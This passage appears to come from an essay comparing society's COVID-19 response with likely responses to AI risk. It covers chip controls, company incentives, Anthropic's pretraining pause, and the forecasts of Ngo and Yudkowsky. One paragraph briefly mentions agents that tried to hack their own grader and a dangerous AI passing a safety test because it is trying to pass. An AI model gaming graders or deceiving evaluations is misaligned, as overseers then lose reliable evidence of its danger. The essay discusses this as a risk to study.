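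Countermeasures against the virus were also easier to carry out. Governments could give everyone good masks and close their borders. Stopping AI would mean controlling computer chips in many countries, including some that profit from them. In written comments from 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how hard this would be. Yudkowsky thought banning AI would be harder than banning chemical weapons, which people found horrible and which made nobody rich. He thought a ban would require credible threats of military action against former allies.

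Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, agreed that an AI ban would be much harder. He added that countries had accepted the ban on chemical weapons largely because the weapons had little military use. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then built the largest such programme in history.

But Shulman also identified one way in which AI is easier to control than a virus. Only one supply chain makes the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single company, ASML. Governments had no comparable supply chain to restrict in 2020, because a virus spreads without one. He thought replacing ASML and its suppliers would take between two and ten years. Yudkowsky found this reasonable and became slightly less pessimistic about controlling chips.

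Dai also noted that a virus can't plan. Mutations may help it escape a vaccine, but only by chance. An AI system could look for weaknesses in the measures against it, as the agents that tried to hack their own grader did in a crude way. The American COVID-19 test failed by accident in February 2020, but a test for dangerous AI might miss the danger because the system is trying to pass. The more capable the system, the less anyone could trust a reassuring result.

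Finally, Dai expected AI to raise all the divisive questions that the virus had raised and several more. People would argue about how to weigh long-term benefits against short-term costs, whether AIs are sentient and have rights, what values they should have, and who should control them. So far, the parties are less divided over AI than this might suggest. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, was among the politicians alarmed in September. But Congress has yet to vote on anything that would force people to take sides.

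### Profit up to an unknown threshold

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* describes COVID-19 as "essentially pure threat", whereas AI also brings large benefits. Yudkowsky thought these benefits made AI even harder to control than nuclear weapons. In his view, more powerful AI makes its owner richer, which a bomb does not, until at some unpredictable point it causes a global catastrophe. He would have been more hopeful if stronger AI brought no extra wealth, or if the level at which it became dangerous were clear in advance.

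An invented example shows how this could lead a company to take too much risk. Suppose the next improvement to its models would earn it $10 billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion, so the company should not go ahead. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, it can lose no more than that. Its own expected loss is only $1 billion, so it makes money on average by taking the risk.

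Anthropic's behaviour in November is a useful test because the company takes these risks more seriously than most and had just called for a slowdown. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei says that no safety incident caused the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

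The pause probably added much less than six weeks of safety. Using its model, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

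Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. He suggested that the law require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The table gives estimates of how long such rules would delay three milestones if companies followed them throughout. The first two columns of estimates come from Lifland, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

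| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period has a limited effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. All these figures come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Still, Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two, and even the 60-day rule would gain about four months.

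Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he had described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day promise, he revised this to 85 km/h. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says, though, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

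The estimates support Yudkowsky's view of the incentives, since even a worried company gave up very little of its progress. But Anthropic acted before an incident forced it to, whereas most of the companies and sports leagues that moved early in 2020 waited until the virus seemed to have reached their own people. One company's restraint is also a poor guide to what a law could achieve, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, while a law could slow them all.

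### Whether people would recognise the danger

Matthew Barnett, a reader who writes about AI forecasting, told Krakovna that the virus resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one. He argued that in a slow takeoff AI would already be doing much of the world's work before anything drastic happened, so its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. The virus was harder to recognise because careful data analysis was needed to show that it was worse than flu, most people did not see it affecting everyone around them, and it mainly killed the old, whose deaths cause less alarm.

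A second reader replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had all been warnings in the two decades before COVID-19. Krakovna agreed, and thought it had been clear early on that COVID-19 was much more contagious than flu. She accepted that epidemics do not become steadily more severe the way AI systems become more capable, and saw this as a reason for optimism about AI.

She did not accept that obvious effects from AI would lead people to expect more powerful systems. If every home had a robot, she wrote, some people would worry more about AI, and others would say that their own robot showed no sign of trying to take over the world. She expected the number of worried people to rise steadily but did not expect a consensus until late. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. Several heads of AI companies now say publicly that progress should slow down, but the head of the company that supplies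 many of their chips disagrees.

AI has no measure as plain as a death count. COVID-19 death counts were late and incomplete, but everyone knew what a death meant, and an adviser could estimate the number of infections from the count. ARC-AGI-3 is among the clearest measures of AI progress, but its scores are much harder to interpret. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize. Neither score measures how much harm the model could do. The test also can't detect further progress once a model reaches 100%, so it stops providing warning just when models become most capable.

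Barnett is probably right that AI's ordinary effects are easier to see than the virus was in February 2020. But people can see what AI does for them without knowing how close it is to being dangerous, which they would need to know to act in time. AI's closest equivalent to a death count might be a count of serious incidents. That count would depend on companies reporting the incidents, which Amodei's proposals would require.

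### Ngo's forecast

In September 2021 Richard Ngo predicted that governments and wider society would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had put into fighting COVID-19. He ranked some large past efforts by how much competent work had gone into them. The COVID-19 response, with its vaccines, lockdowns and mask mandates, ranked above bans on chemical and biological weapons but below nuclear non-proliferation, the International Space Station, climate change, the Apollo moon programme and the two world wars. He thought an effort on AI risk as large as the one on climate change was plausible but not likely.

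Ngo expected people to find more convincing examples of misaligned AI over time. He also thought that problems become easier to understand and solve as they get closer, and he saw this as a main reason why so many predictions of doom have failed. This is close to Schubert's idea of sleepwalk bias.

By December 2026 the effort on AI was far smaller than the effort on COVID-19. Operation Warp Speed alone cost more than a hundred times the starting budget of Britain's AI taskforce, and governments closed much of their economies to slow the virus. The known restrictions on AI are a few blocked or delayed models, some voluntary promises, and a request to pause research that the NSA now disputes.

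The forecast has no deadline, however, so it could still come true. Almost all of the effort against COVID-19 came after hospitals began to fill, so anyone assessing the response at the end of February 2020 would have found very little. Ngo's reasons have also held up better than his conclusion so far, since the incident at OpenAI was the sort of example he expected, and it helped change Amodei's mind. Yudkowsky's rival forecast, that governments would do little in advance, is harder to judge. If the American government really has blocked several models before anyone was hurt, it has done more than he led people to expect, but it is not clear that this amounts to a coordinated plan.

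Ngo did not find his own forecast very reassuring. When he considered what it would take to control AI, he decided that it would need more competent effort than his earlier optimism had allowed for, and he raised his estimate of the risk. An effort the size of the COVID-19 response might also achieve less against AI, because it would go against the interests of the companies involved.
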